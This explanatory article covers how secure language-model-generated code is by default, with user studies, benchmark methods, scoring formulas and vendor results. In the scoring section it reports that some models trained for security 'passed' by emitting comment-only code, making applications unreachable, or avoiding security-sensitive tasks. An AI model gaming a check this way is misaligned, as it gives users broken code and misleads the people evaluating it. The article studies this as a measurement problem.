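# The default security of code written by language models

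## Secure and insecure answers to an ordinary coding request

Most people who ask a large language model for code describe what it should do and leave out security. The code may work as described and still be open to attack. A model's default security is how often its code is free of a given set of flaws when the request does not mention security.

Take a request that a web developer might make on any working day: write a Python function that looks up a user by name in our database. Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. One possible answer builds the SQL query by joining strings:

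```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Another leaves a placeholder in the query and passes the name separately. Programmers call this a parameterised query:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
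```

The developer might test either function by putting Alice and Bob in the table, asking for Alice and checking that exactly one row comes back. Both functions pass this test, and both return an empty list for a name that is not in the table.

The first function makes the name part of the query's text, so the database has no way to distinguish the programmer's characters from those a visitor typed into a search box. In SQL, a single quotation mark ends a piece of text. If the name contains one, the text ends early and the database treats whatever follows as more SQL. A visitor can use this to add a condition that is true of every row, so that a search for one person returns the whole table. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry on this flaw, gives examples of this attack and a worse one, in which the added text deletes the table's contents. In the second function, the query's structure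 is fixed before the value arrives, so the database compares a quotation mark in the name like any other character.

The two functions behave differently even without an attacker. The surname O'Reilly, which MITRE also uses as an example, causes a syntax error in the first function, while the second handles it normally. A functional test with that surname would have exposed the flaw, which the test with Alice does not reveal.

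### Names for flaws, and for the default

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read other people's records. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public numbered list of types of weakness. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that can, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. SQL injection, the flaw in the first function, is CWE-89, and a password written directly into source code is CWE-798. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record describes one publicly reported vulnerability in one real product, so the first function would get a CVE number only if it shipped in a product and somebody reported the flaw.

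The OWASP Top 10 is a coarser list, with broad categories such as injection. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, describes it as a standard awareness document that reflects a broad consensus on the most critical risks to web applications. Researchers use both lists to choose which flaws to test for, so when they call code "secure", they mean that it has none of the flaws they tested for.

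A security-agnostic prompt is an ordinary coding request that describes what the program should do without mentioning security. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) uses six such prompts, each specifying a whole application's functions, data model and endpoints (the addresses at which the application accepts requests) in neutral terms. A second version of each prompt adds a section of security requirements but is otherwise identical. Only the neutral version measures default security. The code is then checked with a static analyser, which searches the source for known flaw patterns, or a security test, which runs the program and tries an attack.

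This section covers code that people request in good faith. It excludes attempts to make a model write harmful code and attacks that plant bad examples in its training data.

### How a model produces code

A language model writes code as it writes prose, one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, about four on average in Codex, the OpenAI model family behind early versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. A decoding procedure picks one and appends it, then the process repeats. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a C program that so far ends with `int main(int argc, char *`. The likely next token is `argv`, because C programs usually continue that way.

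The two Python functions above are identical up to `WHERE name = `. One then continues with a quotation mark and the other with a question mark, and the rest of each function follows from that character. The cycle itself doesn't include running the code or trying an attack on it, but a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands over many steps, can do both between stretches of writing.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following tokens across a very large body of text and code. InCoder, an early open model, learned from 159 gigabytes of openly licensed code in 28 programming languages and 57 gigabytes from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, according to *GenSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to turn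 a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

### Who asks for security, and who checks

A programmer who knows about SQL injection can ask for a parameterised query or notice that one is missing. Anyone else gets whatever code the model writes by default, and recent observation suggests that many programmers who know about SQL injection do too.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The tasks contained no explicit security requirements. All 14 left security out of their first prompt (12 of 14, according to one passage of the paper), though they had just been talking about it. Two caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One saw that a function for updating profiles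 took the user's identity from the request itself, which let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained. The sample is small. The sessions may also understate how carefully people review code that will go live, since one engineer who accepted the output said he would not have done so at work.

Asking for secure code in general terms may not be enough either. *Security of LLM-generated Code*, a 2026 comparison of models, argues that better results require exact instructions, such as telling the model to hash passwords with a salt (add random data to each password and store only the scrambled result). It also argues that most developers lack the security experience to write such instructions.

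The gap is wider among people who do not program. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 to describe how he accepted a model's changes without reading them. The term has since broadened. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) uses it for any software development in which natural language is the main interface and AI does a growing share of the implementation, with varying amounts of human review. This includes both professionals who use agents in their editors and people with little or no programming knowledge who build applications by conversation on platforms such as Bolt and Replit.

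*From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, found that general awareness of the risks in generated code was broadly shared by non-coders, novices and professionals, but the ability to evaluate and debug the code depended on experience. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 informally published accounts, describes people who skipped testing, trusted the output uncritically or asked the model to do the checking. There is also more to check when people use an agent, because an agent that builds a complete web application decides how users log in and which libraries the application depends on. Often no human reads the relevant lines, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected 1,186 validated vulnerabilities from 200 such applications that were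 already deployed.

Models sometimes raise security without being asked. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined DevGPT, a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT, and found 102 that mentioned security. ChatGPT had brought it up unprompted in 69 of these. Most of these remarks were broad reminders, but 24 contained details specific to the user's case, and 14 led the user to ask more. After ChatGPT reminded one user that prepared statements (the mechanism behind parameterised queries) prevent SQL injection, the user asked it to rewrite the code with them. The paper describes such contributions as infrequent, and a reminder beside insecure code helps only if the user reads it and acts on it.

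### Experiments with people and assistants

The first two controlled experiments on whether people write less secure code with an assistant date from 2022. Both used Codex models that have long been superseded, and their results point in different directions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave programming problems to 47 people, most of them students at two American universities. They randomly assigned 33 to a group with a Codex assistant and 14 to a control group without one. Both groups could search the web and knew that the problems were security-related. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks analyzed. On a task that involved signing a message cryptographically, 3% of the assisted group wrote a secure solution, compared with 21% of the control group. On another, which involved opening files only inside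 a permitted directory, the figures were 12% and 29%.

The SQL task, which closely resembled the example above, was to write a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a table. The assistant often built the query by joining strings. The paper reports that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group submitted code open to SQL injection, a statistically significant difference. But its results table gives 21% for the control group, and with groups this small, the difference between 36% and 21% would not be significant. The overall effect is also uncertain, because across all five tasks, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the link between having the assistant and writing less secure code fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

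The results on confidence were more consistent. On every task, the assisted participants rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. On the SQL task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs directly into their editor, compared with 7% for those with security experience.

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small memory-handling errors often become vulnerabilities. Half the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model in their editor. Earlier work had found security flaws in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant contexts, but it assessed the code unedited, whereas these students could edit or reject suggestions. Three of the researchers reviewed every submission together without knowing which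 group it came from. They then ran a non-inferiority test, which is used in medicine to show that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable margin. The assisted group's rate of severe bugs stayed within the chosen margin of 10% of the control group's rate. Of the bugs in the assisted students' code, 63% were in lines the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

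The two results conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues also set one task in C, and it was the only one of their five that showed no sign of harm from the assistant. They found harm in cryptography, file paths and database queries, which have little to do with writing a linked list in C.

Later experiments, with newer models and working developers, have not found that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited 159 developers through the freelance platform Upwork to build registration, login and a personal list of links in Python. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers gave each working submission one point for each of five flaws it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with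 free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. The individual flaws are more telling:

| Share of working submissions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's input runs as code in the page) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
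| Missing or inadequate input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (the site cannot tell whether the user meant to send a request) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Gemini users stored passwords more safely and left fewer openings for SQL injection. Nearly everyone did badly on the other three flaws, with or without Gemini. An assistant can therefore match or beat a freelancer working alone and still leave most applications open to attack. The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security, and they could not see what anyone typed into Gemini.

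In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined the prompts. They had 44 professional developers each complete two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail account with the user's consent. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. No implementation of either task was fully secure. In the connection task, for example, nobody's code checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, which lets an attacker intercept and read the traffic.

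These developers, too, knew that the researchers would assess security. Seven mentioned security in their prompts, and five of the seven had copied the wording from the task description. Afterwards the developers rated whether they had solved each task securely. They recognised as insecure three of the 44 solutions they had written with Copilot and eight of the 44 they had written without it.

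## How generated code is tested and scored

Researchers measure default security with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for a model to complete, together with a procedure for checking whether each program it writes works and whether it is secure. Benchmarks differ in how they do this, and the same model can look much safer on one than on another.

### Tasks, prompts and samples

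Most general coding benchmarks consist of algorithmic problems, which leave little to attack. A security benchmark needs tasks that a programmer could solve either safely or unsafely. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, wrote 119 of them, covering 31 CWE types and five programming languages. In one task, the model must write a function that takes a web address from a user and a domain such as example.com. If the address belongs to the domain, the function returns it. Otherwise it returns the domain's own address. Websites need this check before they forward a visitor, because a link that starts at a trusted site and ends at a fake one is useful for fraud. In simplified form, the deciding line looks like this in an insecure and a secure solution:

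```python
host.endswith(domain)                              # insecure
host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)      # secure
```

Both lines accept blog.example.com and reject another.com, but the first also accepts attack-example.com, a separate domain that an attacker could register. Peng and colleagues wrote a secure reference solution and at least one insecure one for every task. The insecure solutions pass the functional tests but fail a security test, which proves that working code can be unsafe. The secure solution passes all the tests, which proves that code for the task can be both working and secure.

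The prompt has to describe the function completely without hinting at the flaw. Some earlier benchmarks put words like "safe" in variable names or told the model to be careful, and Peng and colleagues left out both. Vague prompts are also a problem, because nobody can test a program whose purpose is unclear. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called CodeGuard+, with 91 prompts revised from older collections. One originally asked for a web page that would "unsubscribe" an email address. The revised prompt says to delete the address from the database and uses a database that runs from a local file, so that a test can check that the row is gone.

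Benchmark designers deliberately choose risky tasks, so a failure rate describes those tasks, not everything people ask for. For example, RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks, includes only tasks for which a static analyser flagged a trial model's solution (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*).

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers usually collect several programs per task. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues drew 100 programs per task at each of four temperatures, plus one by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers even at temperature zero, so Lunghi and colleagues ran each such model three times. Extra samples do not make up for a shortage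 of tasks. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses 2,705 samples but treats them as evidence about 31 task instances, because programs written for the same task are not independent.

Next, functional tests run the program on inputs with known correct results. A program that works must pass these tests even if it is unsafe. The security check then has to separate the safe programs from the unsafe ones, and researchers use four main kinds of checker to do this.

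### Static analysers

Bandit parses Python code into a tree and runs a set of checks over it. Semgrep compares code with patterns written in a similar syntax. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, loads a program into a database and can trace data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. These static analysers don't need a separate test for each task, and they can examine parts of a program that no test reaches. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that some widely used prompt collections have no executable tests, which leaves researchers few automatic alternatives. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) surveyed the 2025 papers in leading software engineering venues and found that eight of the nine on code generation used static analysers.

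A rule describes how code looks, but programmers can write the same behaviour in many ways. CodeQL's rule for the redirect flaw catches the insecure check when `"example.com"` appears directly in the comparison. When Peng and colleagues moved the same text into a variable called `DOMAIN`, the warning disappeared although the flaw remained. Their example of a false alarm is less convincing. The version they call secure keeps the last two parts of the host name and checks whether they end in `example.com`, so `attack-example.com` still passes.

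Analysers can raise false alarms because, to avoid missing flaws, they often assume that a program can take every path through its code. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes a program in which a user's input appears to reach a database query but never does, because of how the program handles a list. The analyser raises an alarm anyway. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) cites a study that identified 27 patterns of false alarm across three commercial products. Many commercial products also require a paid subscription and change with each update, which makes published results hard to reproduce.

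Firouzi and Ghafari measured how often Semgrep and CodeQL are right. Two reviewers, overseen by a faculty expert, checked 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, each for the one flaw its task was meant to provoke. They judged 61% of the programs secure, compared with 60% for Semgrep and 80% for CodeQL. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers' because it missed roughly 200 flawed programs and wrongly flagged about as many secure ones. Its recall, the share of flawed programs it flagged, was 0.54, and its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.52. CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. An analyser can therefore give a plausible average for a model while misclassifying about a third or more of the individual programs.

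The share of insecure programs that static analysers flag also depends heavily on the tasks. Lunghi and colleagues compared warnings from two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, with independent verdicts on working programs from three models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with security tests, the analysers flagged only 4% to 6% of the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs but also most of the secure ones, and a language-model judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged programs safe.

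Analyser errors matter even more when a method uses analysers both to improve the code and to grade it. Lunghi and colleagues tested several methods that use warnings to guide the model. The share of working RiskyPy programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in only two.

### Security tests and exploits

For the redirect task, the security test calls the function with attack-example.com and checks that it returns the safe address. Other CWEval tests set a time limit to catch programs that an attacker could stall with a difficult input. Others compile C code with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory access while the program runs. A good test checks the result and accepts any code that achieves it. *SPLASH* gives the example of a password storage test that hashes the same password twice and checks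 that the two results differ, whichever library the program uses.

Testers can run a complete attack, or exploit, against a whole application over the network, as a real attacker would. BaxBench, a benchmark of web application backends, works this way. A successful exploit shows that the application is insecure, but an application that resists the exploits tried may still be vulnerable to others, so the share of programs that pass is an upper bound on the share that are secure.

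von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, showed how loose the bound can be. They had language models write new exploits for the BaxBench tasks and kept an exploit only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. They then ran the old and new exploits against the same generated applications. The new set marked more than twice as many as insecure. It also missed 164 insecure applications that the experts' original exploits had caught, mostly because it did not look for passwords stored as plain text. Neither set finds everything, and a third would probably lower the bound again.

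Tests can also reject a safe program because it behaves differently from what the test's author expected. von Arx and colleagues found that exploits meant to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious, in both the old set and the new one, because the task didn't specify how much traffic the application should handle. They left these exploits out of their main results. They also found two faulty functional tests in BaxBench.

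Some benchmark designers therefore check that their tests work. For each of its 145 tasks, *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) confirmed that the attack succeeded against the original vulnerable code and failed against the official repair. To make sure the test did not reward only one solution, a reviewer who had not seen the repair wrote another secure version, and 143 of these versions passed. The designers also tried programs that refuse every request. Such programs withstand any attack, so the functional tests have to reject them. The tests did this for all 145 tasks, but only after the designers had strengthened them for six.

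Newer benchmarks increasingly run the generated code. *SECODEPLT* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 5,900 samples, with test cases and working attacks. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), SusVibes covers changes to existing projects and uses security tests from real vulnerability fixes. But *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most benchmarks still rely on static checks of single functions, and concludes that much of the security they report reflects the checker rather than the code.

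### Formal solvers

A formal solver takes a mathematical condition and searches for values that satisfy it. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used one called Z3 on code written by language models. Many C programs reserve memory for `n` integers with this line:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An integer usually takes four bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2^32, so if n is 2^30 + 1, multiplying it by four gives 4. The program reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion. Z3 can find such a value of n, which the paper counts as proof that the flaw is exploitable.

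In 250 programs written by five models, the solver confirmed 90 flaws. Six static analysers together missed 88 of them, and CodeQL missed all 90. The two detections came from a Semgrep rule about a different dangerous function in the same code. Analysers that match patterns or follow data do not do this arithmetic, so the gap is plausible for this type of flaw.

But "proof" is too strong a word for the result. The tool first uses patterns to find suspicious lines, then gives the solver a formula in which `n` can take any value, without establishing that an attacker can choose `n`. On a typical 64-bit computer, C performs this multiplication with 64 bits, so the value above causes no wraparound. Blain and Noiseux selected and ran seven findings and reproduced faults in six. They also founded the company behind the tool, and 72 of its 162 findings on these programs rest on pattern matching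 alone.

Other formal tools analyse more of the program. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, explores a program's behaviour up to a fixed limit, and "verified" means that it found no violation within that limit. Researchers have used it on thousands of C programs written by language models, according to the survey *ESBMC* (2026). *Decalage* (2026) applied ESBMC to generated C++ functions. Some checks ran out of time, and others failed because ESBMC could not process the code. Most of the violations ESBMC reported were in its own simplified models of the C++ library, not in the generated code.

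### Language models as judges

A language model can read a program in almost any language, even an incomplete one, and give a verdict on whether it is vulnerable. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du et al., 2026) tested several models on four collections of labelled code. On average, GPT-4.1 caught 76% of the vulnerable samples, and 59% of its flags were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 88%, but only 52% of its flags were right. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, caught 11%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Verdicts also vary with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt, according to the literature reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2026).

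Human experts are not always a reliable standard for checking automated judges. To validate the OpenAI model they used as a judge for RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts to label the same 50 programs as secure or not. The experts agreed on 33 programs; one labeled 30 secure and the other labeled 17 secure. The model agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other.

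The two reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed almost perfectly, probably because they looked for one named flaw in each program, while Lunghi and colleagues' experts had to decide whether a program contained any exploitable vulnerability. Wu and colleagues found that a model they trained as a judge also did better when they told it which CWE to look for.

### Why security alone is a misleading score

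Any score that counts only the absence of flaws will reward an empty program, which has no vulnerabilities, as well as code that crashes or does not do the task.

SVEN, an early method of training models to write safer code, was evaluated by its "security rate", the share of distinct, compiling programs that are secure. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained with SVEN answered one prompt with nothing but comments, which counted as secure. Removing duplicates also distorts the rate. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, it scores 50%, though a user would get secure code one time in ten. On CodeGuard+, the SVEN-trained model had a security rate of 71.9%, but only 29.1% of its programs were both secure and correct.

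Exploit tests can count broken code as secure. Lunghi and colleagues used 84 BaxBench tasks to test FDSP, a method in which a model rewrites its code in response to an analyser's warnings. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1% to zero, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 2.4%. The model had changed the network address at which the applications listened, so neither users nor attackers could reach them.

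Researchers used to guard against this by testing function on a separate, general benchmark, but Peng and colleagues showed that such a test can miss a loss of function. SafeCoder is another training method for secure code. Its developers had tested security and function on separate benchmarks and reported that it made CodeLlama-7B much more secure without loss of function. On CWEval, which checks both on the same program, the share of working programs fell from 30.8% to 15.4% after SafeCoder training, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations, such as handling files, while keeping its skill at algorithmic puzzles. A general benchmark made up of such puzzles would not reveal the loss.

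CWEval also found problems in how earlier benchmarks detected flaws. CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, includes 1,916 code samples that its own static analyser had once flagged as vulnerable. When Peng and colleagues ran the analyser again on the samples as supplied, it flagged only 562. Many of the samples were fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies, which the analyser could not process properly.

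### The formulas

The standard measure of functional correctness is pass@k, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on Codex. It gives the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. Suppose a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass the functional tests. Then

pass@k = E[1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and E is the average over all tasks. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n are all incorrect.

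For the joint score, Fu and colleagues replace c with sp, the number of programs that pass both the functional tests and the security check:

secure-pass@k = E[1 − C(n−sp, k) / C(n, k)]

Peng and colleagues call the same quantity func-sec@k, and BaxBench calls it sec_pass@k. With k = 1, it is the joint pass rate, the share of programs that are both correct and free of the tested flaws.

Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for one task. If c = 6 of them work and sp = 3 of those are also secure, pass@1 is 6/10 = 0.6 and the joint pass rate is 3/10 = 0.3. The insecure share of working code is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. For k = 5, the joint pass rate is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

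A simpler estimate uses the success rate of 0.3 to calculate 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.83. The Codex paper shows that this method gives too low a result on average. The formula above is unbiased for any number of samples.

The same model produces both the 0.3 and the 0.92. The higher figure applies to a user who receives five programs and can tell which is secure. A user who takes the first answer gets secure, working code three times in ten. CWEval's results show how much this difference can matter. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The insecure share in the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

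| Model | Works (k = 1) | Works and secure (k = 1) | Insecure share of working code | Works and secure (k = 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 38% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 46.7% | 40% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8% | 43.2% | 41% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 35.3% | 50% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 26.5% | 50% | 60.3% |

At k = 50, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are practically level. On a first answer, Haiku is well ahead.

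A low joint pass rate can mean that a model's code is insecure or that it seldom works. The insecure share removes that ambiguity, but it means little when few programs work. One of the models Lunghi and colleagues tested, for example, produced only 12 working applications on BaxBench. A single test run can also yield several figures for the share of insecure code. In one run in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model wrote 28 applications, of which 26 worked and 17 both worked and withstood every exploit. The joint pass rate was therefore 61%, and 35% of the working applications were insecure. Among applications for which every security test ran to completion, working or not, 39% were insecure.

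Wu and colleagues use a score that gives partial credit for function, the Effective Safety Rate (ESR):

ESR = (1/N) Σ f_i · safe_i

N is the number of tasks, with one program for each. f_i is the fraction of functional tests that program i passes, and safe_i is 1 if the checker finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, out of ten programs, three are safe and pass every test, one is safe and passes half, and the rest are unsafe or pass no tests. The ESR is then 0.35, while the joint pass rate is 0.3. An empty program passes no tests, so it adds nothing to the ESR.

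The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Wu and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B on CyberSecEval before and after training it with ProSec, a security method. The share of safe programs rose from 64% to 77%, while the ESR fell from 21% to 10%. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade each program's functionality from 0 to 5, and the ESR here depends on the quality of those grades.

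## Security results on single functions

The simplest way to test default security is to give a model one unfinished function and check whether its completion is secure. In the first large test of this kind, in 2021, researchers wrote 89 incomplete programs, each of which could easily be completed in a way that introduced a particular flaw, and had GitHub Copilot complete them repeatedly. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

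The largest group of tasks consisted of 54 snippets in C and Python, three for each of 18 CWE types from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The researchers used CodeQL to check the completions for most snippets, looking only for the flaw each task targeted, and inspected the rest by hand. They did not test whether the code worked. The 40% figure applies to these deliberately risky tasks, not to Copilot's everyday output.

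### Open-weight models on the Copilot tasks

This test is now known as Asleep at the Keyboard. In *From Model to Breach* (2025), Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues repeated part of it with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They kept the 17 Python tasks that CodeQL could check automatically, corrected errors in four of them and generated 25 completions per task. Depending on the model, between 10.4% and 37.4% of the syntactically valid completions were vulnerable. The researchers concluded that the security of open-weight coding models had "remained largely unchanged over the past three years".

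Their own results are more mixed than that. In three model families, the instruction-tuned version wrote far fewer vulnerable completions than the base version: 11.5% against 28.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 10.4% against 32.8% for CodeGemma and 12.0% against 32.2% for StarCoder-2. In the largest CodeLlama model, the instruction-tuned version did worse, at 37.4% against 27.5%. Newer models were not reliably better either. Qwen3-Coder, at 18.2%, did worse than the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder. None of the 15 models reached Copilot's 40%, but that figure also covers C programs, so it isn't a baseline for a Python-only test.

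The wording of the prompt also affects the vulnerable share. Vallez and colleagues rewrote the 17 tasks as instructions in English, added ten rewordings of each and tested seven models on all of them. The vulnerable share for Qwen3-Coder was 27% on these prompts, nine percentage points higher than on the original snippets. For the largest CodeLlama model it was 32%, five points lower than on the snippets.

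A plain percentage also treats a minor flaw and a disastrous one alike. The researchers therefore proposed a score called Prompt Exposure (PE), which combines how severe a flaw is with how often ordinary requests produce it:

PE = max(0, log₂[ (1/(N+1)) Σ 2^CVSS · P · R ])

The sum runs over a prompt and its N rewordings. CVSS is a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, P is the share of valid completions that are vulnerable, and R estimates how likely people are to phrase the request that way. If a flaw has a severity of 8, half the valid completions contain it, and R is 1 for every wording, then PE is log₂(256 × 0.5), or 7. Each further halving of P lowers PE by one point. A model's overall score averages its prompts' scores on the same exponential scale, so the prompts with the highest PE dominate.

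The seven models rank differently by overall exposure score than by share of vulnerable code. The largest CodeLlama had the highest share of vulnerable code but the best (lowest) exposure score, 3.9. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama had a smaller vulnerable share, 24%, but the worst score, 4.9, because it wrote a few kinds of severe flaw very often.

The scores for individual prompts show which flaws persist. All seven models scored about 7 on a task that risks letting a program access files outside its permitted directory. On the three SQL injection tasks, no model scored above 1.6 and most scored zero. The models had largely stopped building SQL queries from strings in Python, at least for requests this simple.

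### The Veracode series

The longest series of measurements on single functions comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. Its benchmark has 80 tasks, made up of five for each combination of four languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java) and four types of flaw:

- SQL injection (CWE-89).
- Cross-site scripting (CWE-80).
- Log injection (CWE-117), in which a visitor's input goes into a log file unfiltered, so that an attacker can, for example, add a line break and forge an entry.
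- Use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327).

In Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), each task is a single function with part of its body removed and a comment in the gap. In one Python task, the function opens a database and returns the rows it finds, and the comment specifies a query for every column of the users table where the id matches. The model receives only this code and an instruction to fill the gap. It can build the query by joining strings or by using a parameter, and nothing in the task favours either. Veracode left out surrounding code because a model given existing queries will probably copy their style.

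Veracode's own static analyser then checks each completion that compiles. The company picked these four flaws partly because it considers the analyser very accurate on them, so that nobody needs to review the results by hand. Other analysers have a poor record on individual programs, as Firouzi and Ghafari found with Semgrep and CodeQL, so the reliability of the results depends heavily on whether Veracode is right about its own. Veracode does not test whether the code works. A completion that never runs the query would pass, although a manual check of a small sample found this to be extremely rare. The security pass rate is therefore the share of tasks without the targeted flaw, not a joint pass rate for security and functionality.

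Veracode's first round of tests covered more than 100 models. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), which announced the results in July 2025, reported flaws in 45% of tasks. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gave the same figure. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gave 44% and said that performance had plateaued. Three months later, Veracode (2026) announced an average pass rate of 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025.

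| Round | Average pass rate | Highest score among the models listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 55% | – |
| October 2025 | 57% (calculated from 20 scores) | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | – |
| July 2026 | 56% (11 models) | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 62% (18 models) | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

These averages hide very large differences between flaws. The October 2026 figures below come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a developer's blog post that covers that round in detail.

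| Pass rate by flaw | July 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12.0% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

Half of the 80 tasks concern cross-site scripting or log injection, where a model has to identify which values came from a user. A model that solved every SQL and cryptography task and failed all the others would score 50%. In July 2026, six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. The choice of flaws therefore explains much of the apparent ceiling. A model that already handles queries and encryption well can raise its score much further only by making values safe before it puts them into web pages and logs.

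### How much improved in 2026

The rise from 56% to 62% is harder to interpret than the announcement suggests. Vonk confirmed that the 18 published scores average 62.1%, but found that the October pass rates average 50.4% across the four flaws and 52.9% across the four languages. Every task belongs to one flaw and one language, so all three averages should roughly agree. A three-point rise in the pass rate for cross-site scripting, one of the four flaws, would also account for less than one point of the overall increase.

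The July report has the same problem. Its 11 scores average 56.3%, which matches the headline figure. But it also gives 52.4% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for models specialised in coding, and no mixture of those two can average 56.3%. The breakdowns must cover a different set of models, most likely every model Veracode has tested, which its charts plot by release date back to 2023.

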